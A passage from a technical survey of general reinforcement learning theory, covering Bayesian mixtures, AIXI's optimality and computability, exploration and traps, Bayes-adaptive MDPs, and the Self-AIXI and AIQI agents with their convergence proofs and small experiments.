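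Such a state is hard to find because Hutter uses the optimal values to group histories into states, and an agent that already knew those values wouldn't need the MDP. He proposes searching a rich class of state maps for one that represents the values well enough. Bowling and Elelimy doubt that this search can ever finish, because they expect the world to be far more complicated than anything an agent can represent. Hutter's theorem bounds the number of states but not the computation or memory needed to tell which state a history belongs to, so it doesn't settle that disagreement.

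## Theorems on hypothesis-based agents: what priors and updating add

A hypothesis-based agent can learn from whole histories even though no history occurs twice. Each hypothesis gives predictions for every possible history, so the agent can use what it observes after one history to improve its predictions for others. In the corridor, for example, the hypothesis that the agent earns a reward only when its turn matches the sign gains weight with each trial that fits it, and the agent can use that hypothesis in every later trial. The agent needs a grain of truth in its prior rather than a Markov state.

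### Why the mixture's predictions become correct

Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $w(\mu)$ its prior weight. Write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that an environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when the agent takes the actions $a_{1:t}$. The mixture $\xi$ is a weighted sum of such probabilities, none of them negative, and the true environment contributes one of the terms. Therefore

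$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

This property is called dominance, and it limits how often the mixture can be wrong. Suppose first that the environment is deterministic, so $\mu$ gives the actual percepts a probability of 1, and that the agent always predicts the percept with the highest probability under $\xi$. Whenever the agent is wrong, the actual percept had a probability of at most one half, so the probability that $\xi$ gives to the whole sequence falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and never drops below $w(\mu)$. The agent therefore makes at most $\log_2 (1/w(\mu))$ wrong predictions, however long it runs. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the agent makes at most nine wrong predictions.

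In a random environment even an agent that knows $\mu$ makes mistakes, so we have to compare probabilities instead. The logarithms of the step-by-step ratios between $\mu$ and $\xi$ add up to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole sequence, which dominance bounds. Taking expectations gives

$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

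Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the robot that gives equal weight to a fresh and a worn battery, the sum of these terms is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the battery is fresh, the first search adds 0.12 to the sum, because the true probability of staying high is 0.9 and the mixture's is 0.7. Since the terms are never negative and their sum is finite, the expected divergence per step must go to zero.

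A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extends this to predictions about the entire future. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it to prove that the value the mixture gives to the agent's own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. If returns lie between 0 and 1, two distributions over futures that nearly agree give nearly the same expected return. Leike's result holds for any policy and any environment in the class. Unlike the theorems on Q-learning, it doesn't require repeated visits or a condition on learning rates.

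The bound on mistakes doesn't restrict when they occur. Leike notes that the probability Solomonoff's universal mixture assigns to the correct next symbol can approach 1 more slowly than any computable function, even though the total number of mistakes is small.

### An action the agent never tries

All these results concern histories that the agent's own policy produces. The dominance inequality does not include the mixture's predictions about what would follow an untried action, so those predictions can stay wrong forever.

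Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another action, which the agent has never tried, is irreversible. With probability 0.4 it gives 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gives 0 forever. If returns are multiplied by $1-\gamma$, a constant reward has a value equal to itself, so the safe action is worth 0.5 and the untried one 0.4 at any discount. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore takes the safe action and receives 0.5. Both hypotheses predicted that reward with certainty, so its belief stays at 0.4. It then faces the same choice with the same belief at every step and never tries the other action. If that action would have given 1 per step, the agent receives half the reward it could have had.

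This agent satisfies all the constraints on hypothesis-based agents. It gives the true hypothesis a weight of 0.4, it updates by Bayes' rule, and every prediction it makes about percepts it receives is correct. Its values solve the Bellman equation for the mixture exactly, whereas the greedy Q-learner that never tried the better action left an error in its table.

One can defend the agent's choice, since a 60% chance of earning nothing ever again is a good reason not to experiment. The defence is weaker when the experiment is cheap. Suppose the agent can go back to the safe action after one try, and let $p$ be its prior probability that the other action pays 1. Trying it is then worth

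$$p + (1-p)\cdot 0.5\,\gamma,$$

which exceeds 0.5 when $p > (1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this threshold is about 0.09. An agent with $p = 0.4$ tries the action immediately, but one with $p = 0.05$ never does, even though a single test would settle the question and cost at most one reward of 0.5.

### Priors that rule nothing out and still do harm

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct priors for AIXI that have much worse effects. To build what they call a dogmatic prior, they take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. They then add one environment to an ordinary universal mixture. This environment copies the mixture's predictions as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from $\pi$. They give it nearly all the weight and leave a share of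 about $\varepsilon$ for the original mixture.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the added environment and the original mixture predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. The expected value of departing from $\pi$ is less than $\varepsilon$, because the agent would receive no further reward if the added environment were the true one. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as the expected value of doing so is more than $\varepsilon$.

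Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. In Leike's version of this example, AIXI with a dogmatic prior for $\pi$ also gets only a third right, while random guessing would get half.

This prior gives every hypothesis some weight, and it comes from a universal machine. Leike estimates that any program for the original machine runs on the dogmatic one with at most $\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ extra bits, which is seven bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Those seven bits matter little for pure prediction, where they raise the limit on the number of mistakes by seven, but the change of machine can determine every action an agent takes.

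Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. This prior makes percepts independent of actions during that lifetime, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

These constructions are artificial, because someone has to pick the foolish policy first and build the machine around it. They don't show that a reasonable prior would behave this way, but there is no accepted definition of a reasonable universal machine. Leike describes a 2010 attempt to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the distribution it needed does not exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for single agents but acknowledges that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

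### In what sense AIXI is optimal

According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. This is true by definition, and the guarantee is only as good as the prior. Leike and Hutter prove that if we measure AIXI's performance with a different universal prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

Pareto optimality does not depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it when the class contains all computable environments. Suppose some policy $\pi'$ improved on $\pi$. The two must differ somewhere, so after some history $\pi$ is more likely than $\pi'$ to take a certain action. One computable environment reproduces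 that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes this action and 0 forever if it does not. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\pi'$, so $\pi'$ does not improve on $\pi$. The can-collecting robot that always waits is therefore Pareto optimal too.

Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding criterion. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero as the history grows. The strong version requires this to happen with probability 1. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments.

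A better option may open up at any time, and the agent may have to investigate for a whole effective horizon to find it. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all the weight of the discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, 99% of the weight falls on the next 44 steps. An agent that eventually stops investigating will miss an option that opens later. If it keeps investigating forever and there is nothing to find, it suffers a loss of a fixed size each time, so the gap never settles at zero. Weaker versions of the criterion allow these losses because they require only that the average or expected gap goes to zero.

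Bayes-optimal agents fail even the weaker versions. Laurent Orseau proved this for every prior. Leike's proof uses the agent's correct predictions to show that it fails. Suppose the agent investigates infinitely often in an environment $\mu$ where staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step and each investigation leads to a long run of zero rewards.

If the agent kept starting investigations forever, its true value at the start of each one would be close to zero, and by the convergence theorem the mixture's estimate would eventually be close to zero too. But the mixture always assigns staying put a value of at least $w(\mu)/2$, because a correct deterministic hypothesis never loses weight. An agent that maximises expected reward would therefore stay put, so at some point it must stop investigating for good. Now take another environment, identical up to that point, in which any later investigation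 leads to a reward of 1 per step. The agent notices no difference, and the gap stays at 0.5 forever.

A narrower class of hypotheses can restore the guarantee. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its class contains only finite MDPs in which every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, and if its effective horizon grows without limit. The Markov assumption therefore also helps hypothesis-based agents, by restricting what they consider possible. The guarantee can fail if the horizon doesn't grow. The reversible version of the untried action is an MDP with a single state, and at a constant discount of 0.9 the agent with $p = 0.05$ never learns to act well in it.

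### Traps

Suppose that in one environment, going left first gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and going right first gives 0 forever, and that in another environment the rewards are swapped. Either first move leaves the agent with 0 forever in one of the two environments, and nothing it learns afterwards can change that. In that environment, its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows by 1 at every step. No agent can guarantee slower growth in a class that contains both environments.

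An agent can suffer such a disaster and still count as asymptotically optimal, because every policy earns 0 once the agent is in a trap. The criterion also requires the agent to enter possible traps, since any of them might contain something valuable. Leike, who credits the wording to Toby Ord, concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. In the irreversible example, the criterion requires an action that the agent believes has a 60% chance of ruining it, so failing to meet the criterion is not clearly a fault.

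Guarantees on regret therefore need an assumption about the environment. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that acts badly until time $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy can expect nearly as much reward from then on as one that acted optimally all along, with the difference going to zero as $t$ grows.

### Two ways to explore more

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, changes how the agent uses its beliefs but not how it updates them. The agent draws one hypothesis from the posterior. For one effective horizon, it follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and then it draws again. Leike proves that the expected gap to the optimal value goes to zero in every environment of any countable class. The proof requires only that the prior give every environment in the class non-zero weight.

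In a recoverable environment, the average regret per step also goes to zero if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. A constant $\gamma$ satisfies these conditions but makes recoverability hard to achieve, because the effective horizon stays the same length and the agent must recover from later mistakes ever more quickly.

In the reversible example with $p = 0.05$, the agent draws the favourable hypothesis once in 20 draws on average, and then tries the action. If the reward is 1, the agent keeps choosing the action. If the reward is 0, the agent still keeps choosing it until the next draw, and never chooses it again after that. This persistence is one reason Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

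The extra exploration can also greatly reduce reward. In the irreversible example, a Thompson sampler soon takes the irreversible action, and its long-run reward averages 0.4 instead of 0.5. Leike gives another case, to which we have added numbers. One arm of a slot machine pays 0.999, and one of a hundred others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and earns 0.1 less in total than it would by always playing the best arm. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, and so earns about 50 less.

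Lattimore's BayesExp agent instead adds exploration phases to a Bayes-optimal agent. It explores for an effective horizon whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Its average gap goes to zero if the effective horizon grows slowly enough.

The other approach is optimism. Peter Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent into a hypothesis-generating function, which turns the history into a set of hypotheses, and a decision function, which chooses actions given that set. Their rationality axioms for the decision function are weak enough to permit optimism. Their agent finds the policy and hypothesis that together give the highest value, then follows that policy. The hypothesis-generating function depends on what the designer can assume, such as whether the environment is deterministic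 and whether the class is finite.

For a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the true one, the agent only needs to discard hypotheses that its percepts contradict. Suppose it follows the hypothesis with the highest optimal value until that hypothesis is contradicted. This value is at least the true optimal value, because the true environment is never discarded. If the hypothesis predicts correctly for a whole effective horizon, the agent receives almost exactly the rewards it expected, so its policy was nearly optimal. Any step at which the policy is clearly worse than optimal must therefore come less than one effective horizon before a contradiction. With ten hypotheses there can be at most nine contradictions. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the effective horizon is 44 steps, so the agent is clearly suboptimal on at most $9 \times 44 = 396$ steps in total.

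This is a finite bound, not just a limit, and it does not depend on prior weights. But it measures the gap from wherever the agent is, so it shares the weakness of asymptotic optimality. In the irreversible example, the optimist takes the risky action on its first step. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that agents can satisfy such bounds while doing things they obviously should not do.

### How far a computer can approach AIXI

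AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. If it were, a computable environment could simulate it and give reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, then reward 1 forever after the first departure. In Leike's proof, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value in this environment falls to almost 0. But the environment has some positive weight $w$, so departing is worth at least $w$. AIXI would then have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

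Hutter's description of AIXI as limit-computable also needs a qualification, because two actions can have equal value. A program can approximate both values ever more closely, but which approximation is higher may keep changing, so the program may never settle on an action. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that such an $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is limit-computable even with an infinite horizon.

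Their proof requires the recursive definition of value rather than the iterative one Hutter had used. They show that, with discounting and no final step, even the $\varepsilon$-optimal version of the iterative agent is not limit-computable for some universal machines.

### Lost probability and the Bellman equation

The two definitions differ because some programs print a few percepts and then never print another. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI's class has to include them. The probabilities that such a hypothesis assigns to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and the missing probability isn't assigned to any future.

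The recursive definition uses the Bellman equation over histories and counts every reward received before the percepts stop. The iterative definition multiplies the total reward up to step $m$ by the probability of the whole sequence up to $m$, and then lets $m$ grow. It therefore counts rewards only in futures that never end. Hutter's one-line formula uses the same product with a fixed $m$. Leike illustrates the difference with one action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the interaction, and another that gives a tiny reward and then 0 forever. The iterative agent prefers the second, because the first always ends the interaction and so its reward is not counted.

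Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should count as an ending, or "death", since it could instead mean that the hypothesis makes no prediction about what comes next. They propose treating it as complete ignorance and assuming the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. A third option is to renormalise, scaling up the remaining probability until it sums to 1.

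In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of one half that neither this reward nor any later percept arrives. The discount is one half. The recursive values in the table come from the paper, and the other values follow from the same set-up.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
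|---|---|---|
| Recursive: nothing more to earn | 1 | 2/3 |
| Iterative: only endless futures count | 1 | 0 |
| Ignorance: assume the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Renormalised: ignore it | 1 | 2 |

The worst possible reward in this example is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst still prefers action 2. If rewards can be 0 but not negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the ignorance treatment gives the same values as the recursive one. If every reward is negative, an agent that treats missing probability as death prefers to die, because death is worth 0. Adding a constant to all rewards, which is normally harmless, can therefore change what this agent does. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death, but they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

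These differences determine whether AIXI itself is Bellman-consistent. For always taking action 2, the recursive value solves

$$V = \tfrac12\big[\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 V\big],$$

which gives 2/3. The iterative value does not solve this equation, since putting 0 on the right-hand side gives one half. The claim that AIXI's values satisfy a Bellman equation over histories is therefore true of the recursive version, but can fail for the iterative one whenever hypotheses lose probability. The ignorance treatment solves $V = \tfrac12\big[1 + \tfrac12 V\big] + \tfrac12$, and renormalising solves $V = 1 + \tfrac12 V$. Both are Bellman equations too, for different ways of completing the same hypothesis. Bellman consistency thus rules out the iterative definition but cannot decide among the other three, which disagree about which action is better.

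## Theorems joining the two: beliefs as states, and universal agents that learn values

For a robot that doesn't know whether its battery is fresh or worn, the battery reading alone is not a Markov state. The robot's predictions also depend on the weights it gives the two hypotheses, so adding those weights to the state restores the Markov property.

### A belief as part of the state

The same step works for any MDP with unknown transition probabilities and produces a larger MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $b$ is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over the possible transition rules. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, calls these pairs hyper-states and explains why they have the Markov property. Averaging over the belief gives the probability of each next state $s'$. After the agent sees $s'$, Bayes'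 rule determines the new belief $b'$. Neither calculation uses anything else from the history.

The larger MDP has its own Bellman equation, which *Reinforcement Learning* writes as

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s',b')\Big].$$

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but with bounded rewards and a discount below 1 the contraction argument still applies, so the equation has exactly one bounded solution.

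A belief can be compact. The survey represents it as counts of how often each next state has followed each state and action, plus starting counts that express the agent's prior. The predicted probability of a next state is its share of the total count for that state and action. For an action that either gives a reward or doesn't, ten tries can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 different pairs of counts.

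### Two pulls

Suppose an agent has two pulls on a two-armed slot machine, and rewards are not discounted. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.52. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, for which the agent's prior is uniform between 0 and 1. This prior corresponds to starting counts of one win and one loss, so the agent expects 0.5 from the unknown arm.

With a single pull left, the known arm is better. With two pulls left, the agent can use the result of the first to choose the second. If the unknown arm pays, the counts become two wins and one loss, so its predicted probability rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If it doesn't pay, its predicted probability falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to the known arm. The expected total is

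$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac23 + 0.5 \times 0.52 \approx 1.093.$$

The agent learns nothing by starting with the known arm, so it can then expect at most 1.04. It should therefore start with the arm that looks slightly worse, as long as the known arm's reward is below about 0.556. The Bellman equation over hyper-states already includes the benefit of what the agent learns.

At the second pull, the agent faces the same two arms whatever happened before, but its best choice depends on the first result. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) states more generally that the Bayes-optimal policy usually adapts to experience in the original MDP but is an ordinary Markov policy over hyper-states.

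This agent satisfies both textbook conditions in the larger space. It is also a hypothesis-based agent, since it has a class of hypotheses and a prior, updates by Bayes' rule, and plans using the mixture. The two descriptions therefore overlap, so we can't rule out that an agent reasons over hypotheses just because its values solve a Bellman equation over a Markov state.

But the conditions don't determine the prior. A second agent might start with counts of one win and two losses for the unknown arm. Even after a win it would predict only 0.5, which is below 0.52, so a trial could never change its choice, and it pulls the known arm twice. If the unknown arm pays 90% of the time, this agent earns 1.04 on average, while the agent with the uniform prior earns about 1.76. If the arm pays only 10% of the time, the agent with the uniform prior earns about 0.58 and the more pessimistic one still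 earns 1.04. Each agent is Bellman-consistent in its own Markov environment. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes such a policy as the best course of action with respect to the agent's prior belief, and notes that it can't do better in the real MDP than a policy computed with full knowledge of that MDP.

The other drawback is the amount of computation required. If any state can follow any other, $|S|^t$ hyper-states are reachable at a horizon of $t$ steps, according to the survey, which is ten billion for ten states and ten steps. Exact solutions are therefore feasible only for very small problems, and practical methods use approximations such as Thompson sampling.

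AIXI's state has to be the whole history, not just the current observation and the belief, because its hypotheses can make the next percept depend on anything in the past. The history also determines the weights on those hypotheses.

### When a fully observed task becomes partially observed

An agent may need a belief even if it can see a Markov state. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, consider agents that train on a limited set of situations and then act in new ones. In their example, a robot has to feed the otters in a zoo. At the entrance it sees a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters live. It can read the map and go straight there, or look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time.

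In the zoos where it trained, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so going straight to the otters is the best policy. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows instead. The map still contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot may not know how to interpret it. For the robot, this has the same effect as hiding part of the state.

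Ghosh and colleagues make this precise with what they call the epistemic POMDP. They update a prior over MDPs on the training data, and each episode begins with one MDP drawn from the resulting posterior. The agent acts in that MDP and observes its state, but not which MDP it is. If the true MDP comes from the prior, an agent's expected return in new situations equals its expected return in this POMDP. The best policy generally has to remember what has happened during the episode, because those events are evidence about which MDP the agent is in.

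The best policy can even take an action that is wrong in every MDP the agent considers possible. Looking through the windows is an example, because a robot that knew how to read the map would go straight to the otters, whichever reading was correct.

They tested the idea on pictures of clothing. The agent guesses a picture's label, loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and sees the same picture until it guesses correctly. A deep Q-learner, trained on a limited set of pictures, always made the same guess for a given picture, so on a new picture it was either right immediately or wrong at every step. Agents that guessed at random after a mistake, or eliminated labels they had already tried, did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

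Suppose an agent gives one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. If it always guesses the more likely label, it never finishes in one case out of five. If it guesses that label first and rules out wrong guesses, it makes 0.2 mistakes on average. An agent without memory should randomise, and Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs. Here the agent would guess the more likely label two thirds of the time and make 0.8 mistakes on average.

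Maintaining a belief over whole MDPs is impractical for tasks with images, so the paper's algorithm, LEEP, approximates it with an ensemble. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each policy for deviating from a combination of all four. It was tested against PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels per game. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as training continued, eventually doing worse than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not deteriorate.

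These gains support the diagnosis, though the paper describes the method as a crude approximation that uses few samples from the posterior. LEEP's combined policy also has no memory within an episode, so it can't rule out wrong guesses.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans by searching through all its possible futures and taking the best action at every point. Reinforcement learners usually use less computation. They estimate the value of their current behaviour, choose the action that looks best now, and let the estimates improve as the behaviour changes. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent that combines this method with AIXI's hypotheses.

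Self-AIXI has the usual mixture environment $\xi$ and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies. The agent treats its own past actions as data and updates the weights on the policies by Bayes' rule, so $\zeta$ becomes a prediction of what the agent itself will do. Its action is

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts, in the environment $\xi$. Hutter's formula for AIXI has a maximum at every future step, while this one has only the maximum over the present action.

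The can-collecting robot shows how this leads to improvement. Suppose the robot knows the office and at first expects always to wait. On a high battery, searching once and then always waiting is worth 3, while waiting is worth 1, so it searches. On a low battery, waiting is worth 1 and recharging is worth only 0.5, because the robot expects to wait after recharging, so it waits. As it keeps searching on a high battery, its model of itself learns to predict this. The value of a high battery rises to about 3.67, which makes recharging worth about 1.83, so the robot starts to recharge on a low battery. Once its model predicts that too, its values for high and low battery are the optimal 4 and 2.

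Catt and colleagues prove that, on the histories Self-AIXI produces, the expected difference between AIXI's value and Self-AIXI's goes to zero. They assume that the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly it would do after an action it doesn't take. The agent's shortfall is the difference between the optimal value and its own value. Its average shortfall after the worst possible next action can be at most $c$ times its average shortfall after the action it actually takes, where $c$ is smaller than $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that allows a difference of only about 1%. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases.

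As with the action that a Bayesian agent never tries, the difficulty is that Self-AIXI's predictions become accurate for what it does, but not necessarily for what it has stopped doing. Kim and Lee remove the assumption by changing the agent so that it picks a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at every step. Each action then keeps a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, so any short sequence of alternative actions has a positive probability, and predictions that become accurate for the agent's own behaviour must also become accurate for these alternatives. They prove that this agent eventually comes within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in the true environment. This is a stronger result than convergence to AIXI, because AIXI can itself fail to learn to act well.

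### AIQI: hypotheses about returns

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment to work out its values. Kim and Lee's main contribution is AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that doesn't need one. Its hypotheses are return predictors, which take the history and an action and give probabilities for the future reward. The algorithm has five steps.

1. After each action, wait until $H$ rewards have arrived, add them up with the usual discounting and multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$. Round this return down to a multiple of $1/M$.
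2. Insert these rounded returns into the history, but only at every $N$-th step, with $N$ at least $H$. There are $N$ versions of the history, which differ in where the insertions start.
3. For each version, hold a class of return predictors with a prior over them, and update the weights by Bayes' rule whenever a new return becomes available.
4. To choose an action at step $t$, take the version in which a return would come next. For each possible action, use the weighted predictors to calculate the expected return.
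5. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest expected return. Otherwise pick an action at random.

The insertions are periodic because each return is known only after later rewards. Suppose $\gamma = \tfrac12$, $H = N = 3$ and $M = 10$. If the rewards from step 7 onwards are 1, 0 and 1, the return for step 7 is 0.625, which the agent rounds down to 0.6. At step 10 the agent uses the version with returns at steps 1, 4 and 7. It knows all of these, since the last one depends on the rewards of steps 7, 8 and 9. A return for step 9 would also depend on the rewards of steps 10 and 11, which the agent hasn't received yet. At step 11 the agent uses the version with returns at steps 2, 5 and 8.

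For the can-collecting robot, one hypothesis could be that searching with a high battery has a return of 0.6 with probability 0.8, and another that this probability is 0.2. Neither hypothesis models the battery or the cans. If the two start with equal weights and the return is 0.6, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2.

AIQI is thus a hypothesis-based agent without a model of its environment. It bases its predictions on the whole history and assumes no Markov state. It learns by comparing those predictions with the returns it has received, which reinforcement learning calls a Monte Carlo method, and doesn't use Bellman updates, which correct one value estimate with another. AIQI therefore doesn't fit the usual division between value learning with the Markov assumption and Bayesian hypotheses about environments.

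### Why AIQI learns to act well

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal: the gap to the best possible value eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$, but need not go to zero. The theorem requires a grain of truth and suitable parameters. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their formulas give an exploration rate of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of at least 104. With a period of 104, the agent needs 104 separate mixtures, each of which receives a new return only once every 104 steps.

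The proof starts from dominance, as for AIXI, but applies it to returns instead of percepts. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies that the predictions become correct for the agent's own behaviour, and random exploration makes them correct for short departures from that behaviour too. So AIQI eventually chooses a nearly best action, given how it will behave afterwards.

To get from this to a nearly optimal policy overall, Kim and Lee use the Bellman equation over histories. They show that, along a suitable sequence of actions, the gap to the optimal value is at most the loss from the present action plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap at the next step. Applying this bound $L$ times leaves a sum of small one-step losses and a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$. The period includes $N-H$ extra steps so that the predictions can be controlled for all $L$ steps. The proof therefore depends on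 the Bellman equation, even though the agent never uses it.

AIQI is therefore also asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in the mixture environment, so in the long run it comes close to the reward AIXI could earn there. Both results hold only in the limit and don't bound how long learning takes. Because AIQI never stops exploring at random, it will also eventually take an irreversible action that remains available, whatever outcome it expects. Under the theorem's criterion, as under other asymptotic criteria, this doesn't count as a loss.

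### A grain of truth about oneself

AIXI's class must contain the true environment, while AIQI's must contain the true distribution of the agent's own returns. That distribution depends on how AIQI will act, which depends on its predictions and therefore on the class itself. The class of all computable return predictors, though a natural choice, may not contain this distribution, because the agent uses a Bayesian mixture over the class, and that mixture is not computable.

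Kim and Lee's solution is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that reports whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program that queries the oracle about itself and then outputs the opposite of the answer would make any fixed answer false. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold, and AIQI must be free to break ties between actions at random for the same reason. If the class contains all return predictors that a program with this oracle can estimate, and the environment can be estimated the same way, then AIQI's own returns are in the class.

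The construction shows that the assumption can hold, but no ordinary computer can run the oracle. The construction also covers environments that contain other agents of the same type. If each AIQI agent has a grain of truth about the environment the others create, the agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

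### Learning from someone else's actions

AIQI can fail when another policy produces its data. Kim and Lee prove this with an environment that we can reduce to two steps per round. Playing action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, and playing it first and then another action gives 0. Starting with any other action gives 0.2, whatever comes next. Suppose the data come from a player who, after starting with action 1, repeats it 10% of the time.

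In these data, the average reward is 0.1 after starting with action 1 and 0.2 after starting with another action. AIQI learns these averages correctly, so it avoids action 1, even though playing it twice would give a reward of 1. Its predictions are accurate for the player it observed but underestimate what AIQI itself could achieve by starting with action 1.

AIXI doesn't have this problem. Hutter proved that it is self-optimizing, meaning that if any policy can learn to act optimally throughout a class of environments from the given data, AIXI does so too. Catt and colleagues proved the same for Self-AIXI under a further assumption about its model of itself, but they haven't yet found interesting classes of environments where all the assumptions hold.

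Tabular Q-learning would also succeed in the two-step game if its state recorded the first action. After action 1, it would learn that repeating it is worth 1. Its update for the first step uses the maximum over next actions rather than the average over the actions the player took, so it would rate action 1 as the better first move. Bellman updates therefore let an agent learn from behaviour worse than its own, though they are not necessary for learning to act well.

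### Small experiments

Both papers include tests of runnable programs that replace the universal mixture with context tree weighting. This method mixes predictions based on recent contexts of every length up to a fixed limit. The baseline is MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that combines this predictor with a random search through possible futures.

Catt and colleagues changed only how the search simulates later actions. The baseline picks these actions at random, while the new version uses predictions of the agent's own behaviour. Each agent ran once for 10,000 steps on five small tasks, and the table gives the average reward over the last 2,000.

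| Task | Baseline | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock–paper–scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

They regard the differences in the last two rows as insignificant. Both versions still search, so the results show that self-prediction can help planning but don't show that it can replace planning.

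Kim and Lee compared AIQI with the same baseline on the last three tasks, using eight random seeds. AIQI earned more for the same computing time on all three. It doesn't search, so it needs much less time per action. It ran for 100,000 steps and the baseline for 10,000. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee reduced the baseline's search on the grid to 40 simulated futures per action. That may not explain its poor result there, since the baseline used 500 in Catt and colleagues' test and still averaged zero. Kim and Lee set $N = H$, which leaves out the extra steps that their proof needs, so these runs don't test the theorem directly. They note that the baseline can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

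### World models that can be read off from behaviour

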